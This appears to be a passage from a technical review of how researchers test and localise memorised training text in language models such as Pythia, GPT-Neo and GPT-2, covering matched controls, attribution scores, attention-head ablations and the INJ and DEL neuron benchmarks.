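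Edited copies also have the opposite flaw, because the model may have partly memorised them. Cooper and colleagues argue that a near-copy of a training text is not a valid non-member, since almost all of its content was in the training data. Few of Nik Khah's edits would qualify by that standard. An out-of-place word makes the difference between original and edit too large, partial memorisation makes it too small, and a single comparison cannot show which error is greater. Duan and colleagues found that the first error can be much greater than the second. After they changed a tiny fraction of the tokens in training texts, membership tests often classed the edited texts as non-members more confidently than they did true non-members.

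### Comparing with text the model has never seen

To show why matched, unseen controls are necessary, Cooper and colleagues asked OLMo 2 32B to repeat passages supplied in the prompt. The model exactly copied 70.1% of the passages from its training data and 70.6% of the passages written after its training cutoff. Without the second result, the first could look like evidence of memorisation.

Their method turns the comparison into a statistical test. They give every text a score, usually the probability that the model produces it from a given prompt. For a text *s* and *N* unseen controls $W_1, \dots, W_N$, they compute

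$$\hat{p}(s) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : \mathrm{score}(W_i) \ge \mathrm{score}(s)\}}{N + 1}$$

A small value means that hardly any control scores as high as the text. If the text were an unseen text of the same kind as the controls, its rank among them would be random, so a value of 0.001 or less would occur at most one time in a thousand. Anything that raises the scores of seen and unseen texts equally, such as copying from the prompt, makes the test harder to pass and cannot produce a false finding.

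The choice of controls can reverse a result. Under greedy decoding, OLMo 2 reproduced about ten times as many Wikipedia passages with 10-token continuations as with 50-token ones. Cooper and colleagues then scored the same passages by probability and set a threshold for each length so that about one unseen passage in a thousand would exceed it. A 10-token continuation needed a probability above 0.95 to pass, while a 50-token continuation needed only about nine in a million. After they subtracted the expected false positives, 1.06% of the training passages counted as memorised at 10 tokens and 2.64% at 50.

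The researchers matched each book with a newer one by the same author. They compared Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, with a novel he published in 2025. Passages covering 68.5% of the older book had a higher probability than any passage in the newer one. In another thriller, Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct*, only one passage had a higher probability than every passage in its control. But new books can quote old text. The control for *The Hunger Games* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", and the researchers had to remove such quotations because the model had probably memorised them.

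Similar controls should be available for GPT-Neo. The Pile dates from 2020, so any later newsletter notice or web menu could be a control, as long as it is not a near-copy of an older one. Researchers would still have to match these texts on token rarity, because new notices contain new names. Unseen controls would also not rule out the possibility that a component merely responds to familiar text.

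The formula would also work with a head's attribution score in place of the text's probability, to test whether the head responds more strongly to the baseball notice than to nearly all unseen notices of the same kind. But localisation studies test many components at once, and Cooper and colleagues' guarantee covers only one test at a time. With 50 controls, the smallest possible $\hat{p}$ is 1/51, or about 2%, so about three of GPT-Neo 125M's 144 heads would reach it by chance even if none had anything to do with memorisation. With 5,000 controls, the expected number of heads that outscore every control by chance falls to about 0.03.

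## Locating memorisation with controls matched on duplication

Eichin and colleagues compared memorised sequences in the Pythia models with non-recited sequences matched on the number of copies, to separate recitation from familiarity. They started from the three kinds of memorised text that Prashanth and colleagues proposed: recitation, reconstruction and recollection.

### Recited, reconstructed and recollected text

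Prashanth and colleagues set their threshold for recitation at more than five copies by comparing the perplexity of memorised and non-memorised sequences at each number of copies. The two groups' perplexity differed most at six copies and hardly at all in heavily repeated text. Low perplexity is therefore a much better sign of memorisation in rarely repeated text than in heavily repeated text.

A copy here is another occurrence of the 32-token continuation, regardless of the text before it. One recited sequence, a list of the tribes of Israel, has seven copies. A list of successive seasons of a Turkish football league has one copy and counts as reconstructed because it follows a pattern. A description of the Israeli settlement of Revava has two copies and no such pattern, so it counts as recollected. Many other recollected examples are scripture or legal text, which is likely to appear many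 times on the web. Prashanth and colleagues suspect that the model has memorised slight differences in translation or numbering between versions.

Recollection becomes more common in larger models. It makes up 4.5% of the sequences memorised by the 70-million-parameter model and, by the paper's counts, 13.3% of those memorised by the 12-billion-parameter one. (The paper gives 11.34% for the larger model, which does not match its counts.) The same discrepancy affects Prashanth and colleagues' claim that the share of reconstruction increases suddenly late in training, which they suggest reflects a breakthrough in learning complex templates. That share fell slightly by the paper's counts, from 3.0% to 2.9%.

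### Four groups of sequences

For each model, Eichin and colleagues sampled 32 sequences of 64 tokens for each of four groups:

| Copies of the continuation | Model recites it | Model does not recite it |
|---|---|---|
| More than five | Recited | Duplicated control |
| Up to five | Recollected | Control |

Their appendix gives "up to five" for both control groups, but this is probably a misprint. They studied six models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. To exclude reconstruction, they rejected texts with repeated substrings. They also rejected texts with characters typical of code, many capital letters or more than five digits, which removes the imbalance in code that probably affected the comparison by Stoehr and colleagues.

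The matching on duplication is coarse because "more than five" copies has no upper limit. The recited examples that Prashanth and colleagues print have between 7 and 18,963 copies. The recited group could therefore average thousands of copies while the duplicated controls average a dozen. Eichin and colleagues do not report the averages.

Counting duplicates of the continuation alone causes another problem. A duplicated control could be a common newsletter notice that follows the last lines of a news article. The model might have memorised the whole notice and still fail the test, because nothing in the article indicates that the notice comes next.

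Eichin and colleagues matched the groups on duplication but don't describe matching them on token rarity. Prashanth and colleagues studied the same family of deduplicated Pythia models and found that rarely repeated sequences were more likely to be memorised if their continuations had no rare tokens. The recollected group therefore probably contains fewer rare tokens than the controls with up to five copies.

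### Splitting a change in loss into three factors

At each training step, the optimiser moves the model's weights a little. This movement is a sum of parts: one for each training sequence in the batch, one for weight decay (which shrinks all weights slightly) and one for momentum carried over from earlier steps. Eichin and colleagues calculate how much each part changes the loss on a sequence *x*. For part $\rho$ at step *s*, the change is

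$$\mathcal{I}^{\rho}_s(x) = -\,\|\Phi_s(x)\|\;\|u^{\rho}_s\|\;\cos\!\big(\Phi_s(x),\,u^{\rho}_s\big)$$

The first factor is *sensitivity*, the size of the gradient of the loss on *x*, averaged over the path from the old weights to the new ones. The second is the *size* of that part of the update. The third is *alignment*, which measures how closely the update's direction matches the direction that lowers the loss on *x*. With a sensitivity of 2, an update of size 0.01 and an alignment of 0.3, the loss on *x* falls by 2 × 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.006. If the alignment is negative, the loss rises.

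When the update comes from *x* itself, the third factor is called self-alignment. One might expect it to be close to 1, since training on a text moves the weights so as to reduce the loss on that text. It is lower because Adam divides the gradient of each weight by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients:

$$u^{x}_{s,i} \;\propto\; \frac{g_i}{\sqrt{\hat v_i}+\epsilon}$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of weight *i*, $\hat v_i$ is a running average of its squared gradients, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The division changes the relative sizes of the gradients, so the update no longer points in the direction that would reduce the loss fastest.

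The contributions add up exactly to the change in loss only when every part of the update is known. Pythia's checkpoints do not include the optimiser's internal state, so Eichin and colleagues simulated one update at each checkpoint, using a batch of training text with the studied sequences inserted. They omitted momentum and estimated $\hat v$ from 256 other sequences. Their results show how the model would have responded to each sequence at that stage of training, whether or not it had already been trained on that sequence.

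### What differed between the groups

In the one-billion-parameter model, self-alignment was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited sequences through most of training, about 0.25 for recollected ones and about 0.18 for both control groups. If repetition alone increased self-alignment, the duplicated controls should have scored higher than the other controls. The similar scores of the two groups suggest that self-alignment reflects more than familiarity, although the coarse matching leaves some doubt.

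The recited sequences also differed in how other training data affected them. Their alignment with updates from other data turned negative at about step 256 and kept falling until the end of training, while that of the other groups stayed close to zero. Eichin and colleagues infer that other training text constantly overwrites recited passages, so the model needs many copies to restore them. They suggest that recollected passages depend on directions in weight space that other text hardly disturbs.

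Both memorised groups were most sensitive to weight changes in the lower layers, and their self-alignment was also highest there. Among the types of layer, the feed-forward (MLP) layers contributed most to the self-alignment of recited text. Their contribution was about half as large in the controls, where the input embeddings contributed most.

Some of these differences appeared too early to be due to memorisation. The memorised groups had higher self-alignment from the beginning of training. The loss on recollected sequences had diverged from the loss on the controls by step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. A sequence with up to five copies, placed at random in the training data, has at most about a 5% chance of having appeared by then.

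A test of whether memorisation is predictable supports the same conclusion. Eichin and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to separate the 64 memorised sequences from the 64 controls, using the loss, the factors above or both. Up to step 256 it was right 67 to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At step 10,000 it reached 84.4% with the loss alone and 90.6% with both, which rose to a peak of 96.1% at step 40,000. The later gains could well reflect memorisation, but much of the early success must come from the texts themselves, or from copies and near-copies that the model had already seen.

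### How rare tokens could lower self-alignment

Token rarity could produce part of this pattern through the optimiser. A token's input embedding receives a gradient only when the token occurs in the text, so a rare token's embedding has small recent gradients on average. The optimiser divides the embedding's update by the typical size of these gradients, which greatly magnifies the update.

Suppose a text gives a gradient of 1 to a feed-forward weight and 0.1 to a weight in a word's embedding. If the word is common, the typical gradients might also be 1 and 0.1, so the rescaled update is (1, 1). Its alignment with the gradient is 0.77, of which the feed-forward weight contributes 0.70. If the word is rare and the embedding weight's typical gradient is 0.01, the update becomes (1, 10). The alignment then falls to 0.20 and the feed-forward contribution to 0.10, although the text's gradient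 is unchanged.

The feed-forward contribution falls because Eichin and colleagues divide each layer's share by the size of the whole model's update. Controls with more rare tokens would therefore tend to have lower self-alignment overall, with less of it in the feed-forward blocks and a larger share in the embeddings, which is the pattern they found.

The estimate of $\hat v$ may strengthen the effect. The 256 sequences contain about 524,000 tokens, and many rare tokens will not appear in them. As the formula is printed, the estimate for a missing token's embedding is zero, which leaves only $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ in the denominator and would make the simulated update to that embedding enormous.

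This explanation is a conjecture, and it fits only some of the results. If rare tokens enlarged the controls' updates, recollected sequences should have had smaller updates than the controls, but the sizes were similar. Recited sequences did have the smallest updates. Comparing the token frequencies of the four groups would be a simple first check, and repeating the calculation without the embeddings in the denominator would be a better one.

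### Removing the selected weights

Ablation avoids this problem because it tests the effect of the weights directly. For each weight, Eichin and colleagues added up how much its simulated updates had lowered the loss on the 64 memorised sequences. They then set the weights with the highest totals to zero in the final model and checked which sequences it could still reproduce.

The attribution scores were highest in the input embeddings, but zeroing the selected embedding weights damaged the model's predictions on the controls as fast as it stopped recitation. Eichin and colleagues conclude that the high embedding scores are an artefact of training and do not show where memorisation happens. A component can evidently have a very large attribution score without any special role in recall.

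They then excluded the embeddings. In the one-billion-parameter model, zeroing 0.02% of the remaining weights brought the number of recited sequences close to zero, even when the scores were computed from only the first 2,000 training steps. With scores from later in training, zeroing 0.002% (about 20,000 weights) was enough. The smaller ablations raised the controls' loss by less than 0.1. For every model up to 2.8 billion parameters, they found a fraction of weights that could be zeroed to stop recitation while leaving the controls' loss largely unchanged.

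It is surprising that scores from step 2,000 work at all. The model had seen few of the recollected sequences by then, so the scores cannot have identified weights that already stored them. They may have identified general mechanisms that recitation later relied on, or weights where later updates from the same sequences would also have their largest effect.

Eichin and colleagues lean towards the view that a model recites different passages through a shared mechanism. Recited sequences had high alignment with one another's updates throughout training, and until about step 20,000 most of this alignment came from attention heads in the lower layers. A shared mechanism would explain the results so far, because learning different passages would adjust some of the same weights, and removing those weights would stop many recitations at once.

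The scores come only from memorised text, and the baseline was random sets of weights of equal size. As with the high-gradient weights in GPT-Neo, a stricter test would select the weights using the controls instead and check whether zeroing them also stops recitation.

### One attention head in the first layer

Most of the selected weights were in attention layers. Eichin and colleagues therefore took the three attention layers with the highest alignment and zeroed their heads one at a time. Most heads made little difference when zeroed, but zeroing the first head of the first layer left only five recited sequences and one recollected sequence out of 64. It also raised the controls' loss by about 0.25.

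This does considerable damage, although they describe it as leaving large parts of the model intact. An increase of 0.25 means the typical probability of the correct token falls by 22%. The smaller weight ablations also stopped recitation, with less than half that increase.

The two outcomes are hard to compare because a single wrong token makes a sequence fail the recitation test. If an ablation changed 7% of the model's tokens at random, only about 10% of 32-token recitations would remain exact ($0.93^{32} \approx 0.10$), or close to six out of 64. Removing the head could therefore almost eliminate exact recitation by changing a small share of tokens. However, on memorised text a model's preferred token usually has a large lead over the alternatives, so general damage should overturn it less often there than on the controls.

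Comparing the share of tokens that change in each group would be fairer. Eichin and colleagues measured this share for control text in their ablations, but for the single head they report only the loss on control text.

This is the strongest support yet for the claim that an early attention head matters for recitation, because the researchers removed the head, excluded code and included controls with many copies. Their experiment also tests the role of a single head more directly than the study by Stoehr and colleagues, which fine-tuned high-gradient weights from any layer. The researchers compare their result to that study's, but wrongly describe it as having stopped memorisation by fine-tuning a single head.

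The two heads may still do different things. They are in different model families, and Eichin and colleagues do not report which tokens theirs attends to. It could attend mostly to rare words, as the GPT-Neo head does, or to previous tokens or punctuation. The damage to the controls shows that it is not dedicated to recall. It may be a general head that matters more for recitation than for other text, but testing that would require controls with equally rare tokens.

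The single-head result also holds only up to one billion parameters. In models with 1.4 billion or more, no head that Eichin and colleagues tested had a comparable effect. They suggest that larger models have a more refined mechanism with several copies, which would explain why removing one head is not enough. They searched only three layers per model, so they could also have missed an important head in another layer.

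### Guessed and recalled text

Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, studied memorisation through attention patterns. For a text of 64 tokens, one head's attention weights form a 64-by-64 table. The researchers reduced each layer to a single table by taking the largest or the average weight across its heads. They trained convolutional neural networks, often used for images, to sort texts into classes from these tables. If a way of classifying memorised text reflects real differences in attention, the networks should learn it easily.

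They tried 54 classifications on Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, and ranked each by its lowest F1 score for any class. (F1 is high only if the classifier finds most members of a class and is usually right when it assigns a text to it.) Recitation, reconstruction and recollection, with non-memorised text as a fourth class, scored 64.7%. The best classification had three classes and scored 89.0%:

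- *Guessed* text is memorised text that follows a repeating or counting pattern, or whose continuation overlaps heavily with its prefix.
- *Recalled* text is all other memorised text.
- *Non-memorised* text is text that the model does not recite.

Dentan and colleagues describe text in the second class as recalled because of high duplication, but their rule defining the class does not use the number of copies. They also conclude that rarely repeated memorised text involves no distinct attention mechanism, and that memorisation after a few exposures may be an illusion.

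Dentan and colleagues' counts of right and wrong answers support the more modest conclusion that recollection was the hardest class to recognise but still clearly distinguishable. When recollection was a separate class, the networks classified it correctly 67% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They misclassified it as reconstruction in 18% of cases and as recitation in 9%.

Attention weights also differ between often and rarely repeated memorised text, though less clearly than between guessed and recalled text. A simple division into memorised text with more than five copies, memorised text with five or fewer, and non-memorised text scored 80.8%. The best four-class division also used a duplication threshold, set at 50 copies. The difference in attention may come from how the model stores the text or from the kinds of text in each group, which Dentan and colleagues did not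 match.

Text type is a serious confounder here because attention weights strongly reflect a text's form. Line breaks appear as vertical bars in the tables, and repeated phrases appear as diagonal stripes. Repetitive code that the model had never memorised would probably produce diagonal stripes too, so the networks could recognise guessed text largely by its repetitiveness.

Dentan and colleagues located each class by tracing which attention weights raised a network's score for the correct class. They subtracted the average for the other classes, kept the positive values and multiplied them by the actual attention. In the largest model, guessed text depended most on the lower layers, peaking at layer 6 of 36. Recalled text depended most on the last layers, especially on attention from each token to the few before it. Non-memorised text depended more on the middle layers.

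Because of the subtraction, a layer that matters equally for all three classes scores about zero. The method therefore shows which layers differ in attention between the classes, but other layers could be the ones that retrieve a passage. Dentan and colleagues call their localisation indirect and recommend checking it by ablation.

They also use it to reinterpret the head in GPT-Neo. They found that 54% of Stoehr and colleagues' samples were code, whose strict syntax makes continuations easier to guess. They suggest that the emphasis on lower layers reflects this regularity and will not extend to recalled text. This may well be true of the 2024 comparison. But Eichin and colleagues also found the strongest signals in the lower layers after removing code and repeated strings, so code alone is unlikely to explain why those layers matter.

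### The argument for the upper layers

Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, reached the opposite conclusion about depth. They bypassed attention in one layer at a time by making every token attend only to itself:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V \;\longrightarrow\; I\,V$$

Here *Q*, *K* and *V* contain the queries, keys and values for all tokens, and the identity matrix *I* replaces the attention weights. The layer's attention no longer moves information between positions, but the layer still adds to the residual stream, so the disruption is milder than setting its output to zero. The experiments covered two GPT-Neo and four Pythia models with 1.3 to 12 billion parameters, using 15,000 memorised sequences for each family.

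Bypassing attention in the last quarter of GPT-Neo 1.3B's layers often greatly reduced recitation but hardly changed the model's scores on tests of reasoning and language understanding. Bypassing it in the early layers almost eliminated recitation but also reduced the test scores to chance. The other models showed a similar pattern, although recitation fell less in the larger ones. Menta and colleagues conclude that attention in the deeper layers is mainly responsible for memorisation.

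This conclusion is too strong, because the same experiments show that recitation also needs attention in the early layers. When Menta and colleagues bypassed a quarter of the layers at once, exact recitation fell to nearly zero whichever quarter they chose. The last quarter stands out only because bypassing it lowered the test scores least.

Test scores are a poor control for recitation. In PIQA, one of the tests, the model chooses the more sensible of two solutions to an everyday problem. An intervention can change the model's probabilities a lot without changing its choice, whereas the recitation test requires 32 or 50 consecutive tokens to be right. A secondary measure, the share of correct tokens, is only somewhat less strict. It compares the texts position by position, so one inserted word can make every later token count as wrong.

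The best evidence that late attention has a special role is that perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only slightly when Menta and colleagues bypassed the upper layers of the GPT-Neo models. Perplexity is sensitive to small changes in probability, so the model's predictions on ordinary text must have stayed mostly intact. But Wikipedia articles probably differ from the memorised sequences in format, duplication and token rarity. Non-memorised passages from the same sources as the memorised sequences would be a closer control. For these passages, one could count how many tokens of the model's own greedy continuation stay the same under the bypass.

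Menta and colleagues also support their conclusion with a theorem. For a single layer, it limits how much the bypass can change the vector at the last token:

$$\|v_{\mathrm{IA}} - v\| \;\le\; (1+\|W\|)\,M\,(1-\alpha) + \|\epsilon_{\mathrm{IA}}-\epsilon\|$$

Here $v$ and $v_{\mathrm{IA}}$ are the layer's outputs with normal and bypassed attention, and $\alpha$ is the last token's attention to itself. $M$ is the largest distance between the last token's input vector and that of any other token. $W$ is a linear approximation of the feed-forward block, and the last term covers the error in that approximation. If the last token attends mostly to itself, $\alpha$ is close to 1 and the bypass changes little.

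Apart from further approximation error, the next layer can enlarge the difference by a factor of up to $(1+\|W'\|)(1+\alpha')$, where the primes mark that layer's values. For example, ignoring approximation errors, if $\|W\| = 0.5$, $M = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, the difference after the first layer is at most 1.2. If the next layer has $\|W'\| = 0.5$ and $\alpha' = 0.3$, this limit rises to 2.34.

The theorem helps explain why bypassing early attention can do so much damage. But it gives only upper limits, and the actual changes could be far smaller. It also has no term for memorisation, so it applies equally to a memorised notice and a new sentence and cannot show that late attention has a special role in recitation.

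### What the layer claims compare

The studies disagree about layers partly because they compare memorised text with different things.

| Study | Layers it emphasises | What it compares memorised text with | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stoehr and colleagues | Lower | Paragraphs with at most ten correct tokens | None described |
| Eichin and colleagues | Lower | Non-recited sequences with few or many copies | Coarse, on duplication; code removed from all groups |
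| Dentan and colleagues | Lower for guessed text, upper for recalled text | The other classes given to the network | Equal group sizes only |
| Menta and colleagues | Upper | Test scores and Wikipedia perplexity | None |

The results conflict less than they seem to. Eichin and colleagues found that removing certain lower-layer weights stops recitation, and Menta and colleagues found that bypassing early attention does too. Both results suggest that recitation depends on the lower layers. They still differ on how much other text depends on those layers, and the answer varies with the control. Zeroing about 20,000 selected weights in the one-billion-parameter model can leave control text almost unharmed, while bypassing all the attention in an early layer makes a model incoherent.

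Model size also complicates the comparison. The single-head effect occurs only in models of up to one billion parameters, whereas the studies that emphasise upper layers used models of at least 1.3 billion. Memorisation could therefore depend on an early head in smaller models and on upper layers in larger ones. But Eichin and colleagues also stopped recitation by changing small sets of weights, mostly in the lower layers, in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, so size probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

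Dentan and colleagues propose to reconcile the findings by locating guessed text in the lower layers and recalled text in the upper ones. Menta and colleagues did not separate the two in their memorised sequences, so their results cannot confirm this. One could test it by bypassing attention layer by layer on the four groups of Eichin and colleagues, after matching the groups on token rarity and more closely on the number of copies. If attention in the upper layers has a special role in recall, bypassing it should reduce the top token's lead more on recited sequences than on the duplicated controls.

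## Benchmarks in which the true location is known or tested by removal

The disagreement about layers is hard to settle because pretraining leaves no record of where a model stored a text. Chang, Thomason and Jia built two benchmarks to get round this in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (2023). In the first, INJ (for injection), they trained new text into neurons they had chosen and checked whether localisation methods could find those neurons. In the second, DEL (for deletion), they removed the neurons a method had picked for a memorised text and checked what the model could still reproduce.

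Both benchmarks cover only the neurons in the feed-forward blocks, which earlier work described as the model's memory. They therefore cannot be used to test claims about an attention head, such as head 2 in GPT-Neo.

### Writing a sentence into chosen neurons

For INJ, Chang and colleagues used 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the COVID-19 virus. The GPT-2 and Pythia models they tested had trained on older data, so they could not already have memorised the sentences.

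For each sentence, they took a fresh copy of the model and picked 1% of its feed-forward neurons at random from all layers. They froze everything except the output vectors of these neurons, then trained those vectors on the sentence until the average loss was below 0.05, which corresponds to a typical probability above 95% for each correct token. They also ran a version with 0.1% of the neurons.

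Each localisation method then scored all the neurons and picked the top 1% in every layer. If $\Gamma$ is the set of neurons that received the sentence and $\hat\Gamma$ is the set the method picked, the result is

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|\Gamma \cap \hat\Gamma|}{|\Gamma|}$$

Picking 1% of neurons at random gives a recall of about 1%.

The "true" location is slightly uncertain because some of the chosen neurons may store very little of the sentence. Changing a neuron's output vector by $\Delta v_i$ changes the feed-forward block's output by $h_i\,\Delta v_i$, where $h_i$ is the neuron's activation. If a neuron hardly activates on the sentence, training its output vector has almost no effect on the block's output, and a method would be right to skip that neuron. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee that every chosen neuron contributes.

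### Five ways of scoring a neuron

The most direct method, Zero-Out, sets one neuron at a time to zero and scores each neuron by how much the loss on the memorised text increases. This takes about eight and a half hours per text on the larger Pythia model (6.9 billion parameters), so there are no Zero-Out results for it.

Activations is the cheapest method. It multiplies the size of a neuron's activation by the length of its output vector and averages over the *T* tokens of the continuation:

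$$A(i) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} |h_{i,t}|\,\|v_i\|$$

This measures how much a neuron adds to the residual stream, regardless of whether the addition makes the correct token more likely.

Integrated gradients does take the correct token into account. It scales a layer's activations from zero up to their actual values and adds up each neuron's effect on the probability *P* of the correct token along the way:

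$$\mathrm{IG}_i(h) = h_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha h)}{\partial h_i}\, d\alpha$$

The path includes the part where the probability was still rising, so when the model is already certain of the token, the score should shrink less than an ordinary gradient does.

Chang and colleagues adapted the last two methods, Slimming and Hard Concrete, from research on shrinking models. Both multiply each neuron by a mask value between 0 and 1 and learn all the mask values together. Slimming minimises

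$$\mathrm{NLL}(x; m) + \lambda \sum_i |m_i|$$

The first term keeps the model reciting the text, and the second pushes every mask value towards zero. The neurons whose values stay high are the most important for reciting the text. Slimming often ends with intermediate values such as 0.4, although in the later test each neuron is either on or off. Hard Concrete adds random noise to the mask during training in a way that encourages values close to 0 or 1.

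None of the five methods uses a control text, so a neuron that handles the memorised text's rare words can score as high as one that stores the text.

### How much of the location the methods find

The table gives the recall, in per cent, when researchers inject a sentence into 1% of the neurons and each method picks 1%.

| Method | GPT-2 124M | GPT-2 XL | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
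| Hard Concrete | 49.5 | 29.7 | 34.3 | 36.8 |
| Slimming | 48.1 | 19.3 | 37.0 | 39.9 |
| Zero-Out | 24.9 | 4.1 | 10.6 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 20.5 | 4.3 | 11.6 | 12.8 |
| Activations | 3.0 | 2.1 | 7.8 | 7.9 |
| Chance | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Pythia 6.9B has 32 layers with 16,384 feed-forward neurons each, or 524,288 in total, and about 5,243 of them (1%) receive the sentence. Hard Concrete picks about the same number of neurons with a recall of 36.8%, so about 1,930 of its picks are right and roughly 3,300 are wrong. Picking 5% of the neurons raises its recall to 76.4%, but only about 15% of those picks are right.

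All the methods beat chance, and the two that learn a mask are clearly the best. Chang and colleagues suggest that these two do better because they evaluate many neurons together. The effect of removing one neuron can be a poor predictor of the effect of removing a group, for example if another neuron can compensate for its loss. The result held when the researchers doubled the number of sentences and when they chose different random neurons.

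Recall was generally higher when the sentence was injected into only 0.1% of the neurons. Hard Concrete found between 46% and 56% of these neurons across the four models when it picked as many as had been injected. This recall is better than it looks in the smallest model, GPT-2 124M, which has only about 37 injected neurons. That is an average of three per layer, but a random draw puts one in some layers and six in others, so a method that picks exactly three in each layer could find only about 77% of them even if its scores were perfect.

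Chang and colleagues rank Activations last overall, but in the 0.1% version it did better than integrated gradients on both Pythia models (34.0% against 29.3% on the larger one). INJ may also be unfair to Activations, because the injection changes only the output vectors. A neuron's activation changes only if an earlier layer has altered its input.

### High scores in the bottom layers

For the results above, Chang and colleagues selected the same number of neurons from every layer. When they instead selected the highest-scoring neurons from the whole model, recall fell in most cases. In GPT-2 XL, Hard Concrete dropped from 29.7% to 21.8%, Slimming from 19.3% to 5.2%, and integrated gradients from 4.3% to 1.4%, barely above chance.

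All the methods gave higher scores to neurons in the bottom layers and picked hardly any from the upper ones, but the injected neurons came equally from all layers.

Even when the storage location favours no layer, the attribution scores point to the bottom layers of the model. This is probably the study's most useful result for judging claims about lower layers. The scores may still be correct as measures of importance, because neurons that help to process every text also matter for reciting this one, but that importance does not show where the text is stored.

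A study that ranks components by their scores on memorised text alone could therefore pick out the lower layers regardless of where the text is stored. Comparing these scores with those of control texts removes the bias if it is equally strong for both. Stoehr and colleagues compared their gradients this way, so this bias alone does not explain their result. Eichin and colleagues also compared layers across memorised and control groups, but they used only memorised text to select the weights to remove.

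### Deleting one memorised text at a time

INJ tests whether a method can find text that researchers have put in a known place. DEL tests methods on text that models memorised during ordinary training and whose location is unknown.

Chang and colleagues searched 102,400 Pythia training sequences for those in which the models, given a 32-token prefix, could reproduce the next 48 tokens almost exactly. They removed repetitive texts and near-copies, which left 505 sequences for each of the two Pythia models. The training data of GPT-2 XL is not public, so they collected 105 texts for it by hand, including quotations from Churchill and *Dune*, the signs of the zodiac and the MIT software licence.

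For each text, they removed the neurons a method had picked and counted how many tokens of the continuation the model still predicted correctly. They did the same for all the other memorised texts in the collection, which should have been unaffected if the neurons were specific to the target. They always gave the model the correct preceding tokens, so one mistake did not affect later predictions. This makes the measure much less sensitive to slight damage than the exact-match test Eichin and colleagues used.

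The results below come from removing 0.5% of the neurons in every layer of Pythia 6.9B except the bottom one, about 2,500 neurons in all.

| Method | Accuracy on target text | Accuracy on other memorised texts | Change in perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | −57.7 points | −14.7 points | 0.52 |
| Slimming | −48.7 | −11.3 | 0.58 |
| Integrated gradients | −32.3 | −4.9 | 0.37 |
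| Activations | −26.8 | −8.1 | 0.45 |
| Random neurons | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.02 |

Removing the neurons that Hard Concrete selects makes the model recite about 28 fewer of the target's 48 tokens and about seven fewer tokens of the average other memorised text. Removing random neurons makes almost no difference, so the methods find neurons that matter for recitation, and these neurons matter more for the target than for other memorised texts.

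Hard Concrete looks less specific than integrated gradients in this table partly because it does more damage overall. When it removes only 0.1% of the neurons, accuracy falls by 29.2 points on the target and 3.8 on the others, similar to integrated gradients at 0.5%. In Pythia 2.8B, integrated gradients does better in the same comparison. Both methods lower accuracy on the target by about 30 points, but Hard Concrete lowers it by 3.7 points on the other texts and integrated gradients by only 2.1. So Hard Concrete finds neurons with larger effects, but they are not clearly more specific to one text.

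Chang and colleagues also tested whether a single layer holds most of a memorised text. In GPT-2 XL, removing 0.1% of the neurons in each of 47 layers takes out about 300. When they removed 300 neurons from one layer instead, they erased far less of the target in nearly every case. With Zero-Out and Activations, even removing five times as many neurons from one layer erased less than spreading the removal over 47 layers, except when that layer was near the bottom of the model. They conclude that a memorised text depends on a few neurons in each of many layers.

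### Why the bottom layer was left out

The first layer was the exception. Removing the selected neurons there erased much of the target but also badly damaged the other memorised texts. Chang and colleagues therefore left that layer out of the main DEL tests. They think the bottom layers mostly process basic information that the model needs for any text.

They are probably right, but the experiment does not establish it, because the other texts in the comparison were all memorised too. If every recitation relied on the same memory mechanism in the first layer, removing it would cause the same damage. Ruling this out would require making the same removals and measuring the loss on text the model has not memorised. Haviv and colleagues' test on idioms also lacks this comparison.

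Stopping recitation is an especially weak test of claims about a model's lowest layers, because almost any substantial damage to the first layer could stop it. The main DEL results exclude the first layer, so they don't test claims about it either. Removals that leave non-memorised text intact, such as Eichin and colleagues' smallest weight ablations, provide better evidence.

### Shared memory or rare tokens

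In DEL, some of the other texts damaged are related to the target text. In GPT-2 XL, removing the neurons that Hard Concrete found for one postal address also harmed other addresses, and removing those for one literary passage affected other poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. The methods also picked a small set of neurons involved in recalling both the order of the zodiac signs and the order of the planets.

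Chang and colleagues offer two explanations. The methods may fail to isolate the neurons specific to a text, or the model may use the same neurons for related texts. They found web pages that quote several famous poems and books, and such pages could lead a model to store those texts together.

*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) gives some support to the second explanation by showing that such damage depends partly on the model. Its experiment varied only the model and kept the data and the three removal algorithms the same. Models with less overlap between their representations of different knowledge consistently lost less of what they were meant to keep. A better localisation method may therefore be unable to avoid all of the damage in DEL.

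Token rarity is a third possibility. Addresses contain unusual street names and numbers, and the zodiac and the planets are both lists of names. Neurons that help to process or predict such tokens would matter for all of these texts, even if they stored none of them. Failure to isolate one text therefore fits a shared memory mechanism and a rare-token mechanism equally well. The two differ in what they predict for text that DEL does not include:

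| If the selected neurons are | Other memorised texts | Non-memorised text with equally rare tokens | Non-memorised text with common tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared memory mechanism | Harmed | Mostly unharmed | Mostly unharmed |
| A rare-token mechanism | Harmed where tokens are rare | Harmed just as much | Mostly unharmed |

DEL's measure of perplexity on ordinary text does not fill this gap, because an average could easily hide damage to rare tokens. With Hard Concrete, perplexity in Pythia 6.9B changed by 0.52 from a starting value of 5.24. A rise of that size adds only about 0.09 to the average loss. But if the whole increase fell on the rarest 5% of tokens, their average loss would rise by about 1.9, which would make the correct token less than a sixth as probable.

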